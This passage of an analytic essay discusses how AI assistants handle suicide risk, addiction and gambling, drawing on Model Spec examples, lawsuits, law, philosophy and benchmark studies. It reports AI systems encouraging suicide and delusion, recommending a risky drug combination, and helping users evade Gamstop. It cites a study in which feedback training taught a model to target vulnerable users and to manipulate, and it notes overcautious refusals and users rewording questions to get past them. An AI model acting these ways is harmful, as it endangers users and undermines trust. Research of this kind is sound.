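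Human judges have trouble too. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, clinicians who used shared criteria to rate simulated conversations reached a reliability score of 0.77, above the usual minimum of 0.70. But in a study that Peart and colleagues cite, three psychiatrists agreed poorly on 360 replies because they gave different priority to safety, keeping the person engaged, and cultural context.

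Finding the moment a conversation goes wrong is even harder. For *DistressBench* (2026), clinicians judged the final reply in each conversation and agreed fairly well, scoring 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they judged the same conversations turn by turn, their agreement fell to about 0.03, and the researchers withdrew that measure.

### A lost job, unpaid rent and a rope

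OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives an example in which a user who has lost a job and can't pay the rent asks where to buy a rope. The approved reply expresses concern for the user's safety and suggests a mental health professional or a crisis line, without naming any shops. The reply marked as a violation sympathises and then mentions hardware stores and online retailers. The rule applies when an ambiguous statement is "paired with concerning details about distress or harmful means".

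| What the user writes | Most natural reading | Suitable reply |
|---|---|---|
| Asks where to buy rope | An errand | Names a shop |
| Has lost a job, can't pay the rent and asks what to do | Money trouble | Sympathy and help with the rent |
| Has lost a job, can't pay the rent and asks where to buy rope | Possible danger to life | Asks about suicide before anything else |
| The same, but needs to tie a mattress to the car by Friday | Moving out | Names a shop, helps with the rent and asks how the user is coping |
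| The same, and adds that everyone would be better off without them | Probable danger to life | Treats it as a crisis |

The rope turns the second message into the third only because nothing explains why the user wants it, since rope doesn't help with paying rent. Once the user mentions the mattress, the same losses explain why they need rope for a move, and the assistant can again treat the purchase as the user's own business. The user could be lying about the mattress, but an assistant that disbelieved every ordinary explanation couldn't help people with ordinary tasks such as moving house.

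If the assistant misses the cue, it helps a person who may be in crisis take a practical step towards a suicide attempt. It also loses what may be anyone's only chance to ask the person about suicide. The user can find a shop's address elsewhere, so withholding it protects them less than talking with them does, though a delay has some value when a crisis may pass within hours.

If the assistant wrongly treats a mention of a lost job as a sign of suicide risk, someone who needs rope for moving house gets a crisis line number instead of an answer about rope. This does much less damage than missing a real risk, and the user can correct the mistake with one more message. But a user who feels accused may not mention the lost job next time, and the assistant will then have less information if that user is at risk.

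OpenAI's approved reply would be better if it asked directly whether the user is thinking about suicide. The assistant could first acknowledge that losing a job and facing eviction is a lot to deal with. Soft paternalism allows the short delay this causes, and the user's answer would also show whether they are considering suicide at all. The part of the reply that OpenAI prints also doesn't mention the rent, which the user can't pay whether or not they are suicidal.

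The example is also easier than a real conversation, because it gives all three facts in two sentences. A real user might mention the job on Monday and the rope on Thursday. Peart and colleagues describe an experiment that gave three assistants the same signs of suicide risk in different forms. The assistants responded appropriately in 87.5 per cent of cases when the signs came in one prompt, and in 50 per cent when they came over five turns. The single prompt also told the assistants to consider everything the user had said, so spreading the signs over several turns doesn't account for the whole difference.

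### Austin Gordon

Families and users have sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT did much worse than miss warning signs. These allegations are limited evidence, because lawyers choose which messages to quote and a suicide rarely has a single cause. It is still useful to ask whether ChatGPT allegedly deferred to the user's choice, missed the signs or encouraged the act, since each failure would need a different remedy.

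Austin Gordon died by suicide in 2025, aged 40. His mother, Stephanie Gray, sued OpenAI in January 2026. *Tell Everyone* (Cole, 2026) draws on her complaint and the memories of Gordon's former partner, Megan Jones. Gordon began using ChatGPT in early 2023, mainly for silly stories and jokes. By late 2024, according to Gray, he and the chatbot had nicknames for each other and it had called itself his "digital father".

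After Gordon ended the relationship with Jones in 2025, he told ChatGPT that he wanted her back, though it was probably a bad idea. ChatGPT agreed that it was, for now, and promised that he could keep talking to it "no matter what you do". Taken alone, the reply is kind and doesn't simply tell him what he wants to hear. Gray's argument is about what such replies became over many months. She blames "excessive sycophancy", humanlike features and a memory that deepened the intimacy. She also alleges that ChatGPT later turned a picture book he had loved as a child into a lullaby about his death.

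If the last allegation is true, ChatGPT's main failure was encouragement. It wrote a text about his dying, so it could hardly have missed the subject. It also did more than leave the decision to him, because a comforting picture of death makes dying more attractive. When Gray sued, OpenAI called the death tragic, said it was reviewing the filing, and pointed to its continuing work on how ChatGPT responds to distress.

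### Mathias Habib and the defence in the Raine case

Mathias Habib died by suicide at 15. His family's lawyers, including Tech Justice Law (2026), sued OpenAI in San Francisco in October. They allege that over three months ChatGPT led him, without prompting, into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering and death was freedom. They describe him as healthy, with no history of mental illness, and say a police investigation found no family or emotional cause.

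On this account, ChatGPT helped produce Habib's choice rather than deferring to one he had already made. Missing warning signs may also have contributed, depending on what he wrote. The claim is hard to assess without the full conversations. Serious philosophers and whole religions have taught that life is suffering, and a 15-year-old may reasonably ask about them. An assistant is teaching him if it explains such a view, presents the counterarguments and asks why he is interested. If it keeps returning to the view and presents death as the way out, it is encouraging suicide, even if it never mentions the act itself.

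OpenAI set out its defence most fully in an earlier case about a minor. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, sued the company in August 2025. In its answer that November, OpenAI denied causing his death. It argued that he had broken its terms of use and got round its safeguards, that he had been at risk long before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had directed him to help more than 100 times.

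The last point is weaker than it looks, because offering help does not cancel harmful content in the same reply. Liao and colleagues rightly still flag such replies as harmful. The misuse argument also fits poorly with OpenAI's own rules. The best reason for refusing to help anyone with self-harm, whatever they say, is that the wish may not be a free choice, and that reason is stronger for a 16-year-old boy. OpenAI can reply that it is disputing what caused his death, not whether he chose freely.

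### Michael Lines

Michael Lines, who has bipolar disorder, survived a suicide attempt. *OpenAI faces suit after bipolar user's brush with death* (So, 2026) reports that he first used ChatGPT for routine topics such as weightlifting and nutrition, and later told it his diagnosis and medicines. He alleges that during a manic episode in 2025, it encouraged his belief that he was Jesus Christ and at times posed as God. When he wrote that he had attempted suicide, it allegedly replied that he was "in control of the next step". He says it tried to re-engage him a few days later with a message that seemed to invite another attempt.

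All three failures may be present here. If the chatbot failed to recognise the mania, it did so despite having the diagnosis. The gravest allegation about the weeks before the attempt is that it encouraged the delusion. Its reply after the attempt is the clearest example of mistaken deference in the three cases, because it used the language of autonomy with a man in a medical emergency. Telling someone that the next step is theirs may be right when they are deciding about a job, but it is dangerous after a suicide attempt. The chatbot should have urged him to call an ambulance at once.

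A diagnosis matters only for the choices it affects, so Lines should still have been able to get a straight answer about weightlifting. Developers could easily overreact to this case by training a model to doubt everything a user with bipolar disorder wants.

Gordon and Lines both used GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI found too sycophantic, so their cases are weak evidence of how current models behave. No court has yet found the allegations true. The Habib family's lawyers expect their case to join a coordinated proceeding in San Francisco, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) describes families there who are still finding out whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

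States have also sued, starting with Florida in June 2026. On 14 October, eight more attorneys general announced suits, which Bernard and Hendrix (2026) describe in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* as coordinated but separately filed.

### Encouraging or assisting suicide as a crime

The Suicide Act 1961 ended the crime of suicide in England and Wales, but helping someone else do it is still a crime. A person commits the offence by doing something capable of encouraging or assisting another person's suicide or attempted suicide, if they intend to encourage or assist it. The maximum sentence is 14 years. The offender need not know the other person, and commits the offence even if nobody attempts suicide.

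Under English law, a person who assists a suicide cannot use the other person's wish to die as a defence. But prosecutors consider whether a case is in the public interest, and their published policy counts a "voluntary, clear, settled and informed" decision by the person who died as a reason against prosecuting. English law thus treats voluntariness much as Feinberg did, but the helper learns only afterwards whether it was enough to prevent prosecution.

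The offence of encouraging suicide is hard to apply to chatbots because it requires intention. A chatbot is not a legal person, so it can't commit a crime. To convict the company, prosecutors would have to show that someone whose intentions count as the company's meant to encourage suicide. Knowing that a model sometimes goes wrong does not amount to that intention. Someone who deliberately built a chatbot to talk people into suicide could be guilty.

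California's Penal Code makes it a felony to deliberately aid, advise or encourage another person's suicide, but exempts people who follow the state's assisted dying law. California courts have read the offence narrowly. In 1988 an appeal court rejected a claim by the parents of a 19-year-old who had died after listening to Ozzy Osbourne's records, partly because a song released to the public is not deliberate help to a particular listener. A chatbot's reply is easier to connect to a death than a song is, because it answers one person who has described their own situation, but it is still difficult to show that the help was deliberate.

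Tech Justice Law accuses OpenAI of deliberately aiding and encouraging suicide, but most of the families' claims, including negligence and product liability, do not require proof that the company wanted anyone to die. Since January 2026, California has also barred developers from arguing in their defense that an AI system caused the harm autonomously.

When the first suits were filed, courts had not settled whether a chatbot's output is protected speech, or whether the law that shields websites from liability for their users' posts also covers AI-generated text. According to Peart and colleagues, a judge in a case against Character.AI declined to rule that the chatbot's output was protected speech. By October 2025 no court had decided the second question. Google and Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle several families' suits, and courts do not decide such questions when a case settles.

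### Duties on companies that run chatbots

California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, regulates companion chatbots, which it defines as systems that give humanlike replies and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. The law excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service. A general assistant with a memory and a warm manner could well fall under the definition, even if its maker doesn't call it a companion.

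Operators must have and publish a protocol for preventing their chatbots from producing content about suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express thoughts of suicide or self-harm to a crisis service. At least every three hours, operators must also remind any user they know is a minor that the chatbot is an AI and that the user should take a break. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they made. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

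New York has required reasonable efforts to detect and address suicidal ideation since November 2025. Peart and colleagues report that the UK's Online Safety Act applies to some generative AI services, but that general-purpose assistants have so far fallen outside its definitions.

The American laws apply when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The user who asked about a rope did neither explicitly, so an assistant might name a hardware store without breaching the duty to refer. Peart and colleagues criticise both state laws for leaving out distress that users express indirectly. But under a wider duty, a company might be sued for every hint it missed, so it would attach a crisis line to many requests for rope.

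### A hotline number in place of an answer

Some people who mention suicide need an answer more than a referral. A woman whose brother has died may want to know how to tell her children. A student may want a suicide rate. A man who has had suicidal thoughts for 15 years may want help getting through a bad evening, and probably already knows the crisis number. If an assistant gives them only that crisis number, it has intervened mistakenly.

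Researchers have measured this error much less than the opposite one, but some evidence exists. In 2024, Gemini refused even low-risk questions, which would have failed the student and probably the sister. The same year, Siddals and colleagues published interviews with 19 people who used chatbots for their mental health, some of whom described feeling rejected when safety guardrails cut in while they were upset. The sample was small, the participants had mostly liked using chatbots, and the models are now old.

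OpenAI accepts the complaint in principle. In one example from 2025, a user says they have let everyone down and might kill themselves. One reply says the assistant is not a therapist and gives a hotline number, and OpenAI marks it as a violation. OpenAI also rejects a reply that changes the subject. The approved reply responds to what the person said before giving the same number.

Current tests give developers little reason to stop their models from overreacting. Peart and colleagues counted a reply as adequate if it was at least as strong as the support workers wanted, so a model that stopped every task to discuss the user's safety would have scored 100 per cent. Their figures suggest some overreaction. When the remarks came together, Claude Opus 5 gave the strongest response in 92 per cent of 270 conversations, or about 248, leaving 22 that got a weaker one. Because 30 of the 270 involved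 mild signs of depression, for which the support workers had wanted only a gentle suggestion, at least eight of those 30 got the strongest response. A tired student who wanted a recipe might have found that excessive, though a worried friend might have responded the same way.

Unhelpful replies can also deprive people of support they value. In a survey of 2,000 British adults by the charity Mental Health UK, which Peart and colleagues cite, 37 per cent had used a chatbot for their mental health. Two-thirds of those users found it beneficial, and a fifth said it had helped them avoid a possible crisis, but 11 per cent said they had received harmful information about suicide. These are self-reports, and nobody can verify that a crisis was avoided. Still, about a quarter had turned to a chatbot because of long waits for care, so a reply that only refers them to care may send them back to a queue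 they are already in.

For the man with long-term suicidal thoughts, the assistant could ask whether tonight feels different from other bad nights, because a change would matter more than the thoughts. If tonight feels the same, the assistant can help him with what he asked for, starting with what has worked before and who might keep him company. It can mention the crisis line once, at the end. SB 243 requires a referral when he says he has suicidal thoughts, but it does not require the assistant to withhold its answer.

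## Drug use, gambling and addiction

A suicidal crisis often passes within hours, but an addiction can last for years and consist of thousands of choices that each look ordinary. Suppose a man opens a betting app on a Saturday night. He knows the odds, he is sober, nobody is pressing him, and he would probably pass a clinical test of capacity. But he has spent all week resolving not to bet. An assistant that wants to respect his choice has to decide whether to treat the bet or the earlier resolution as his choice.

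Most people who ask about drugs or betting are not addicted. The Mental Health and Wellbeing Commission's *AOD Harm reduction evidence brief August 2026* (2026) reports that around 75 per cent of New Zealand adults drink alcohol and nearly 20 per cent use illegal drugs each year. Most of these drinkers and drug users are not addicted, so an assistant that treated every question about cannabis as a sign of addiction would usually be wrong.

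### Willing and unwilling addicts

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known account of this conflict in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). People want things, such as a drug, and also have wishes about which of their wants should move them to act. Frankfurt's unwilling addict wants both to take the drug and to abstain, and he wants to act on the desire to abstain. When he takes the drug anyway, he acts against his own will. The willing addict has the same craving but is glad of it, and would try to revive it if it faded. Frankfurt held that this man takes the drug of his own free will, even though he would have taken it whether or not he approved of the craving.

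Users sometimes show which of the two they resemble. One asks what to eat before a night of drinking. Another writes, "I promised myself I wouldn't drink tonight and I'm about to." An assistant can help the second user keep his promise without replacing his judgement with its own, because he has said which desire he wants to act on.

Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a desire about one's desires is still only a desire, so it is unclear why it should have more authority than any other. Someone whose parents taught him that all drinking is sinful may wish he didn't want wine, but that wish may be less his own than his enjoyment of wine. The willing addict, too, may have accepted his addiction only because stopping seemed hopeless. An assistant can therefore treat what users say about their own desires as good evidence, but not as conclusive.

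### Rational addiction and reversed plans

In *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (1988), the economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy argued that addiction need not involve any inner conflict. They call a good addictive if past use makes present use more attractive, and harmfully addictive if past use also lowers later wellbeing. In their model, the addict foresees these effects and chooses the path that gives the most satisfaction over a lifetime. A woman who starts smoking at 20 has already allowed for the cravings and the likely illness. If they were right, an assistant could treat a request for betting odds like a request for a recipe.

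The theory predicts that smokers will cut down as soon as they expect higher prices, and that a lasting price rise will reduce smoking more in the long run than at first. In 1994, Becker, Murphy and Michael Grossman found both patterns in American cigarette sales. A permanent 10 per cent price rise cut consumption by about 4 per cent in the short run and 7.5 per cent in the long run. But in 2004, Auld and Grootendorst showed that the same method, applied to similar sales data, makes milk, eggs and oranges look rationally addictive too.

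The theory also does not easily explain why people pay to have temptation removed. Someone whose plans never change gains nothing by locking a betting app. Economists explain the lock by present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to whatever happens now. In a simple version of the model that David Laibson set out in 1997, a person halves the value of everything that happens after today.

Suppose a bet on Saturday brings 60 points of excitement that day and 100 points of lost money and misery on Sunday.

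| How the person discounts the future | Value of the bet, judged on Monday | Value of the bet, judged on Saturday |
|---|---|---|
| Halves everything after today | 30 − 50 = **−20** | 60 − 50 = **+10** |
| Takes off a tenth for each day of waiting | 35 − 53 = **−18** | 60 − 90 = **−30** |
| Takes off half for each day of waiting | 1.9 − 1.6 = **+0.3** | 60 − 50 = **+10** |

Only the first person changes their mind. On Monday they would give up as much as 20 points to have somebody lock the app, but on Saturday they look for a way around the lock. The third person is extremely impatient but consistent, and planned to bet all along.

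The first person's Monday plan has a good claim to respect because they will agree with it again on Sunday. But their excitement on Saturday is real, so it counts too. Present bias is also very common. People without an addiction join gyms and don't go, and nobody thinks this entitles others to force them to.

### Disease or choice

Many neuroscientists regard addiction as a disease that damages the ability to choose. *Neurobiologic Advances from the Brain Disease Model of Addiction* (Volkow, Koob and McLellan, 2016) describes three changes in the brain: ordinary rewards have less effect, reminders of the drug set off strong cravings, and the prefrontal regions that support self-control work less well. On this account, the man with the betting app is less able to act on his resolution.

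The psychologist Gene Heyman argued in *Addiction: A Disorder of Choice* (2009) that addicted people respond to incentives much as others do. Most stop, often without treatment, and give ordinary reasons such as money, work and children. Heyman's evidence includes American soldiers who became addicted to heroin in Vietnam. Only about one in eight became addicted again within three years of coming home.

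*Probability and Predictors of Remission* (Lopez-Quintero et al., 2011) used a large American survey to estimate how long dependence lasted among people who had ever had it, and its findings support him on how many people recover.

| Dependence on | Time until half had recovered | Share expected to recover eventually |
|---|---|---|
| Nicotine | About 26 years | 84% |
| Alcohol | About 14 years | 91% |
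| Cannabis | About 6 years | 97% |
| Cocaine | About 5 years | 99% |

These figures probably overstate recovery. The survey left out people who had died or were in prison, and it relied on memories going back decades. "Recovered" means a person no longer met the definition of dependence, so some were still using the drug and some would relapse. The estimate for cocaine rests on about 400 people, and the table does not cover heroin.

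Smokers recover most slowly, although nicotine disrupts daily life far less than cocaine does. Heyman's theory explains this well. A legal drug whose worst effects come late gives people fewer immediate reasons to stop. But 14 years is a long time to keep drinking, and a person who eventually stops may have found every earlier attempt very hard. The figures are evidence against the idea that addicted people cannot choose, but they are consistent with the idea that choosing is much harder for them.

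In *The Purpose in Chronic Addiction* (2012), the philosopher Hanna Pickard argues that some people keep using drugs despite obvious harm because the drugs often serve a purpose for them, such as relieving the distress of a mental disorder, and because many have little else to look forward to. She thinks they keep enough control to be responsible for what they do, and that others can hold them responsible without blaming them.

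Pickard's view is the most useful of these for an assistant. If a user says drinking is the only thing that gets her to sleep, another list of the dangers of alcohol is unlikely to help, but a conversation about sleep might. The short delay that soft paternalism allows is less useful here than in a suicidal crisis, because the craving will return next week, and nobody could justify suspending a person's right to choose for the 14 years an alcohol problem may last.

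### Whether a heroin user can consent to heroin

Several countries, starting with Switzerland in 1994, have prescribed heroin to people for whom other treatments failed. In *Cynthia's Dilemma* (2002), the philosopher Louis Charland asked whether a heroin user, Cynthia, can validly consent to this treatment. She may understand everything the doctor tells her, but Charland argued that her need for heroin is compulsive and has changed what she values, so she cannot really weigh an offer of it. He thought doctors should presume that people in her position are not competent to accept it.

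Bennett Foddy and Julian Savulescu argued in *Addiction and Autonomy* (2006) that a craving is a strong desire for something pleasant, and that a person who has one can still choose, just as a very hungry man can consent to a meal. In their view, people call the desire for heroin a compulsion largely because they disapprove of it.

Adrian Carter and Wayne Hall took a more cautious position in 2008. They found no good evidence that addiction removes the capacity to consent, since addicted people turn down drugs when the consequences of taking them are serious enough. But intoxication and acute withdrawal can impair anyone's judgement, so researchers should ask for consent at other times. This is the most convincing of the three positions. It keeps the valid part of Charland's worry, that a woman in withdrawal who can get free heroin by signing a form is under great pressure to sign. It also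 fits the principle that capacity is specific to one decision at one time.

Charland's presumption also doesn't account for the fact that Cynthia will probably buy heroin on the street if the clinic turns her away. In a Canadian trial that Oviedo-Joekes and colleagues reported in 2009, 88 per cent of patients offered prescribed heroin stayed in treatment for a year, compared with 54 per cent of those offered methadone. A good result does not make the choice to take prescribed heroin voluntary, but it weakens the case for protecting patients from that choice.

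### What clinicians do

Clinicians can help someone without first settling these disputes. Motivational interviewing, which the psychologists William Miller and Stephen Rollnick developed from the 1980s, starts from the observation that most people with an addiction have mixed feelings about it. If a counsellor argues for stopping, the patient tends to argue for carrying on, and may persuade himself. The counsellor therefore asks open questions, reflects back the answers, and tries to draw out the patient's own reasons for change.

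In motivational interviewing, a counsellor may ask a patient how important drinking less is to him, on a scale from 0 to 10. If he says 4, the counsellor asks why he didn't say 1. To answer, he has to explain why drinking less matters to him. Counsellors call such statements "change talk", and *A Change Talk Model for Abstinence* describes a classifier that detects them in online meetings of gamblers. The method's benefits are modest. A 2023 Cochrane review of 93 trials found that it may reduce substance use compared with no treatment, but the effect shrank over time.

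The method respects the patient's decision but is not neutral, because the counsellor encourages only one side of his mixed feelings. That is fair when he has come for help with his drinking. If someone had only asked about wine, an assistant that quietly used the same technique would be steering them without being asked to.

Harm reduction means helping people who continue a risky practice do it with less damage. The NZ Drug Foundation says that services offer information, tools and support without requiring anyone to stop or cut down. IAPAC's *What Is Harm Reduction?* measures success by people's quality of life and wellbeing, not necessarily by whether all drug use ends.

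North America's first supervised injection site opened in Vancouver in September 2003. People brought their own drugs and injected them where nurses could respond to an overdose. In a 2011 paper in *The Lancet*, Marshall and colleagues compared overdose deaths before and after the site opened. Within 500 metres of it, the rate fell by 35 per cent, from 254 to 165 deaths per 100,000 person-years, compared with 9 per cent in the rest of the city. A general change in the drug supply is therefore unlikely to explain the whole drop near the site. Still, the study covered one site, the result only just reached statistical significance, and critics have pointed to heavier policing nearby.

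A nurse at a supervised injection site advises people who are going to inject to do it there. She doesn't forbid injecting, and she can give this advice without approving of it. The objection that a safer room makes injecting easier has some force, since the nurse is assisting as well as informing. It would have more force if the people who came would otherwise not have used heroin.

An assistant can give much of the same advice. Someone who plans to take an opioid is safer with a friend present who can recognise an overdose and has naloxone to reverse it. Reading this does no harm to a person who then decides against the drug. *How a concerned family member, friend or member of the public*, which sets out guidelines on helping someone with gambling problems, includes harm reduction suggestions for when the person decides to carry on gambling. One was to keep a record of wins and losses,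 which the panel of people with lived experience rated lower than the panel of professionals did.

### A request from an earlier self

Suppose a woman recovering from a gambling problem tells an assistant in March never to help her with betting, even if she begs. In October she asks it for the odds on Saturday's match.

The case for answering is that she is an adult asking about something lawful, and that people are allowed to change their minds. After seven months, she could have good reasons for changing hers. Assistants normally follow a user's latest instruction, and Mill would have been uneasy about a promise that bound her permanently, since he would not let people sign away their future freedom.

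But if the assistant always follows the latest instruction, her request in March achieved nothing. She made it because she expected that she would later want the odds and ask for them. Honoring it also doesn't require the kind of prediction that OpenAI warns its models against, because she told the assistant what she had decided on reflection.

Holding to her earlier request does little harm, because she can find the odds elsewhere in a minute and the assistant's refusal only delays her. The refusal is also not clearly paternalistic. She consented to it, which matters under Dworkin's definition, and the assistant is replacing her judgement today with her own earlier judgement, which matters under Shiffrin's.

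The best answer is to treat her earlier request as a delay, so that a preference she has only on Saturday doesn't override it. The assistant can remind her of what she asked, say that it won't give odds today, and ask how her week has been. It can add that she is free to cancel the rule, but that the change will take effect on Monday, after the match. If she still wants the rule gone then, the assistant should drop it without making her argue for it.

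The earlier request should count for less if her husband dictated it, or if she wrote it at three in the morning after a heavy loss and never thought about it again. It also may not cover what she is asking now. If she wants help with her son's probability homework, the assistant should help.

Formal schemes already work similarly. *The nature of gambling-related harm for adults* describes self-exclusion, by which people bar themselves from gambling venues and websites for a set period. Britain's online scheme, Gamstop, lets people choose a minimum term, which they cannot cancel early. An assistant could likewise agree the terms when the user makes the request, including how long it lasts and how to lift it. It should also warn her if it might lose the instruction, and mention Gamstop and the gambling blocks that many banks offer, which don't depend on the assistant's memory.

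Chatbots have undermined self-exclusion schemes such as Gamstop. *AI chatbots lure vulnerable gamblers to unlicensed betting websites* (Peigné and Portocarrero, 2026) describes how reporters tested seven chatbots in ten European countries over two weeks. When they asked for the top ten online casinos not on Gamstop, all seven chatbots recommended sites where users could get round it. Grok praised the "fewer regulatory restrictions", while ChatGPT added that players must do their own safety checks. Across the whole test, Claude was the most likely to avoid naming unlicensed operators. OpenAI said that ChatGPT had refused to facilitate illicit behaviour and had given facts and lawful alternatives.

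A user who asks for casinos outside Gamstop, the UK's self-exclusion scheme for online gambling, may want bigger bonuses, but a more obvious reason is that they have signed up to Gamstop. The request is therefore evidence that they had decided to stop gambling, even if the assistant has never talked to them before. A good reply would ask about that decision and not list any casinos.

### Training on users' approval

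A model can learn to favor the Saturday preference. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained small language models on feedback from a second model, which played the users and gave each reply the equivalent of a thumbs up or down. The researchers retrained the chatbot on these ratings, collected new conversations and repeated the process.

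In one set of conversations, users told the chatbot about urges, such as wanting to take drugs, and rewarded it for supporting them. The chatbot had already had safety training and almost always behaved well at first, but within a few rounds it was encouraging drug use, violence and theft. In one example, it urged a recovering methamphetamine user to take the drug to get through his working week.

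The researchers then made only 2 per cent of the simulated users vulnerable in this way. The chatbot learned to recognise them and encouraged only them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity barely detected the change. Mixing in safety examples, even as three-quarters of the training data, did little to stop the behaviour. Removing conversations that another model judged harmful worked better, but in a separate flight-booking task it taught the chatbot a subtler tactic, which was to talk the user out of travelling instead of lying that a booking had gone through.

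Present bias helps explain the result. Users approve of the encouragement when it feels good, and their later regret never enters the training data. The simulation cannot show how often real users would reward such replies, and it used models far weaker than today's. But the 2 per cent result means a developer could not rule out the problem by checking that most users get good advice.

### Tests on drug and gambling questions

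Later tests have found models both too cautious and not cautious enough. In *HRIPBench*, Wang, Diao and colleagues (2025) put 2,160 questions to 11 models and compared the answers with harm reduction sources. On yes-or-no questions about safety, such as whether someone can drive after taking a certain drug, every model was right less than 90 per cent of the time when relying on its own knowledge. Most mistakes were overly cautious, and one medical model answered no to almost everything. GPT-4.1's yes answers were right 96 per cent of the time, but it answered no to 22 per cent of the questions whose correct answer was yes.

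When Wang and colleagues asked about mixing drugs, the models usually overstated the danger but occasionally understated it badly. OpenAI's o4-mini described mixing opioids with ketamine as low risk under medical supervision, although the source classed the combination as dangerous because a person who passes out may choke on vomit. Giving the models trusted documents to consult removed the worst understatements but made milder ones more common. Some services restrict the chatbot to vetted material. According to TalkingDrugs, an Australian chatbot called dib draws only on the Alcohol and Drug Foundation's website.

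Overly cautious answers from AI systems can be dangerous. In *Evaluating Harm Reduction Advice From Large Language Models*, Choo, Smith and colleagues (2026) asked four models 12 questions in July 2025 about the filters that people use to remove impurities before injecting crushed tablets. On a 60-point scale, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 87 per cent, ChatGPT-4o 77 per cent, a version of DeepSeek R1 22 per cent and Llama 4 18 per cent. The last two refused to explain how to use a filter. DeepSeek also advised against using any filter because of the risk of infection, although filters reduce that risk. Someone who followed that advice and still injected would be worse off than if they had used a filter.

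Models also adjust to who seems to be asking. Kaur, Ayad and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Asking?*, took questions from an online forum for people recovering from opioid addiction and rewrote each as if a patient, a relative or a professional had sent it. Across five models, replies to patients and relatives contained 17 per cent more support but 19 per cent less knowledge than replies to professionals. A simpler answer may suit a man who is vomiting on his third day without opioids, but he needs the facts at least as much as a nurse does, and some facts are vital. PsyPost describes a test in which an AI tool answered questions about addiction without warning that withdrawal from alcohol or benzodiazepines can be fatal.

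A chatbot can also err by agreeing too much. *Initial Risk Probing and Feasibility Testing of Glow* (2026) tested a chatbot that coaches people recovering from drug use. One of the chatbot's two agents mishandled 10 of 18 risky messages, and the other mishandled 2 of 21. When a user said that smoking all day kept them functioning, the chatbot answered that this made total sense and that smoking could feel like "a necessary tool". A counsellor trained in motivational interviewing might also begin by reflecting the user's view, but would then ask what the smoking was making harder.

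The evidence on gambling is thinner. For *Can Large Language Models address problem gambling?*, 23 treatment professionals compared replies from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 to nine prompts, and one fault they found was that some replies encouraged users to keep gambling. Tulane University's *I Asked AI Chatbots About Problem Gambling* (2025) describes a test in which a CNET journalist asked for betting tips, then about problem gambling, then for tips again. ChatGPT and Gemini both gave tips the second time without mentioning the question about problem gambling. The journalist had not asked them to stop helping, so this is a less serious failure than ignoring the woman's request in March, but an assistant that took the question into account would at least have mentioned it.

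All these tests used models that developers have since replaced, and they mostly asked single questions.

### Sam Nelson

Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old psychology student in California, died of an accidental overdose on 31 May 2025. SFGATE's *A Calif. teen trusted ChatGPT for drug advice* (2026) reported that he had long asked ChatGPT about drugs. His parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 12 May 2026 (PPC Land, 2026). According to Insurance Journal's *California Suit Claims OpenAI Chatbot Gave Advice That Led to Fatal Overdose* (2026), they allege that ChatGPT encouraged him to take Xanax, a sedative, for nausea caused by kratom, a herbal product with opioid-like effects. They say the combination of kratom, Xanax and alcohol killed him.

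ABA Journal's *Parents accuse ChatGPT of assisting in son's drug-induced death* describes an allegation that the chatbot gave the son no warning of the risk. DoubleBlind reports that it did warn him about alcohol and that he had been drinking anyway. OpenAI says the version he used is no longer available. No court has ruled on the claims.

DoubleBlind reports that Nelson repeatedly told ChatGPT he wanted to avoid overdosing, so he was looking for harm reduction. His parents say ChatGPT instead recommended adding a sedative to a drug with opioid-like effects. A harm reduction worker would have advised against that combination and asked what else he had taken and whether anyone was with him. Recommending a second drug goes well beyond informing him about the first. The case is therefore a strong argument for giving people who use drugs better advice, rather than for refusing to discuss drugs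 with them.

A refusal may achieve little. WHMI reports that in an earlier exchange, when ChatGPT told Nelson it was unsafe to combine cannabis with a high dose of Xanax, he changed "high dose" to "moderate amount" and asked again. In a 2025 test that PBS describes, researchers got past refusals just as easily by saying that the information was for a presentation or a friend. An assistant should answer the reworded question in light of the original, because the user is more likely to be seeking a different answer than to have lowered the dose.

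WHMI also reports that Nelson had told his mother about his addiction and that a clinic had drawn up a treatment plan the day before he died. The chatbot should have given him the same warning whether or not his choices that night were voluntary.

### Driving, childcare and household debt

Drug use and gambling can also fail the check on who else is affected, and the law is a poor guide to when they do. In a 2010 study by Nutt, King and Phillips, a panel of British experts scored drugs from 0 to 100 for harm. Alcohol, though legal, got 46 points for harm to people other than the user, compared with 21 for heroin and 17 for crack cocaine. Heroin and crack scored higher than alcohol for harm to the user. Alcohol's score partly reflects how many people drink, so it is a poor measure of the harm any one drinker does. An AI system should judge a single request by what the user will be doing.

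| What the user says | Who else is at risk | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|---|
| Is drinking at home and has nowhere to go | Nobody | Answer the question |
| Has been drinking and asks for the quickest drive home | Passengers and everyone on the road | Decline the route and help find another way home |
| Will take a drug while a sober partner looks after the baby | Nobody, if the partner has agreed | Give safety advice |
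| Will take a drug while alone with a toddler | The child | Say so, and help find someone to take over |
| Bets spare money from their own account | Nobody | Answer, unless the user has asked it not to |
| Bets the rent from a joint account | The partner and any children | Decline to help place the bet and turn to the rent |

Impaired driving is the easiest of these cases to classify because the danger is immediate and the other people on the road have not agreed to the risk. The assistant does not need to know whether the driver is addicted. It should offer to find a taxi or a bus, since someone who only gets a refusal can still drive.

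The assistant should not assume that a parent who uses drugs is a danger to their children. A mother who drinks after a grandmother has collected the children exposes them to little risk that evening. If she is alone with a two-year-old and expects to pass out, the child may be in danger within the hour. The assistant can distinguish these cases by asking who is with the child tonight. She is more likely to answer truthfully if the assistant has not already lectured her.

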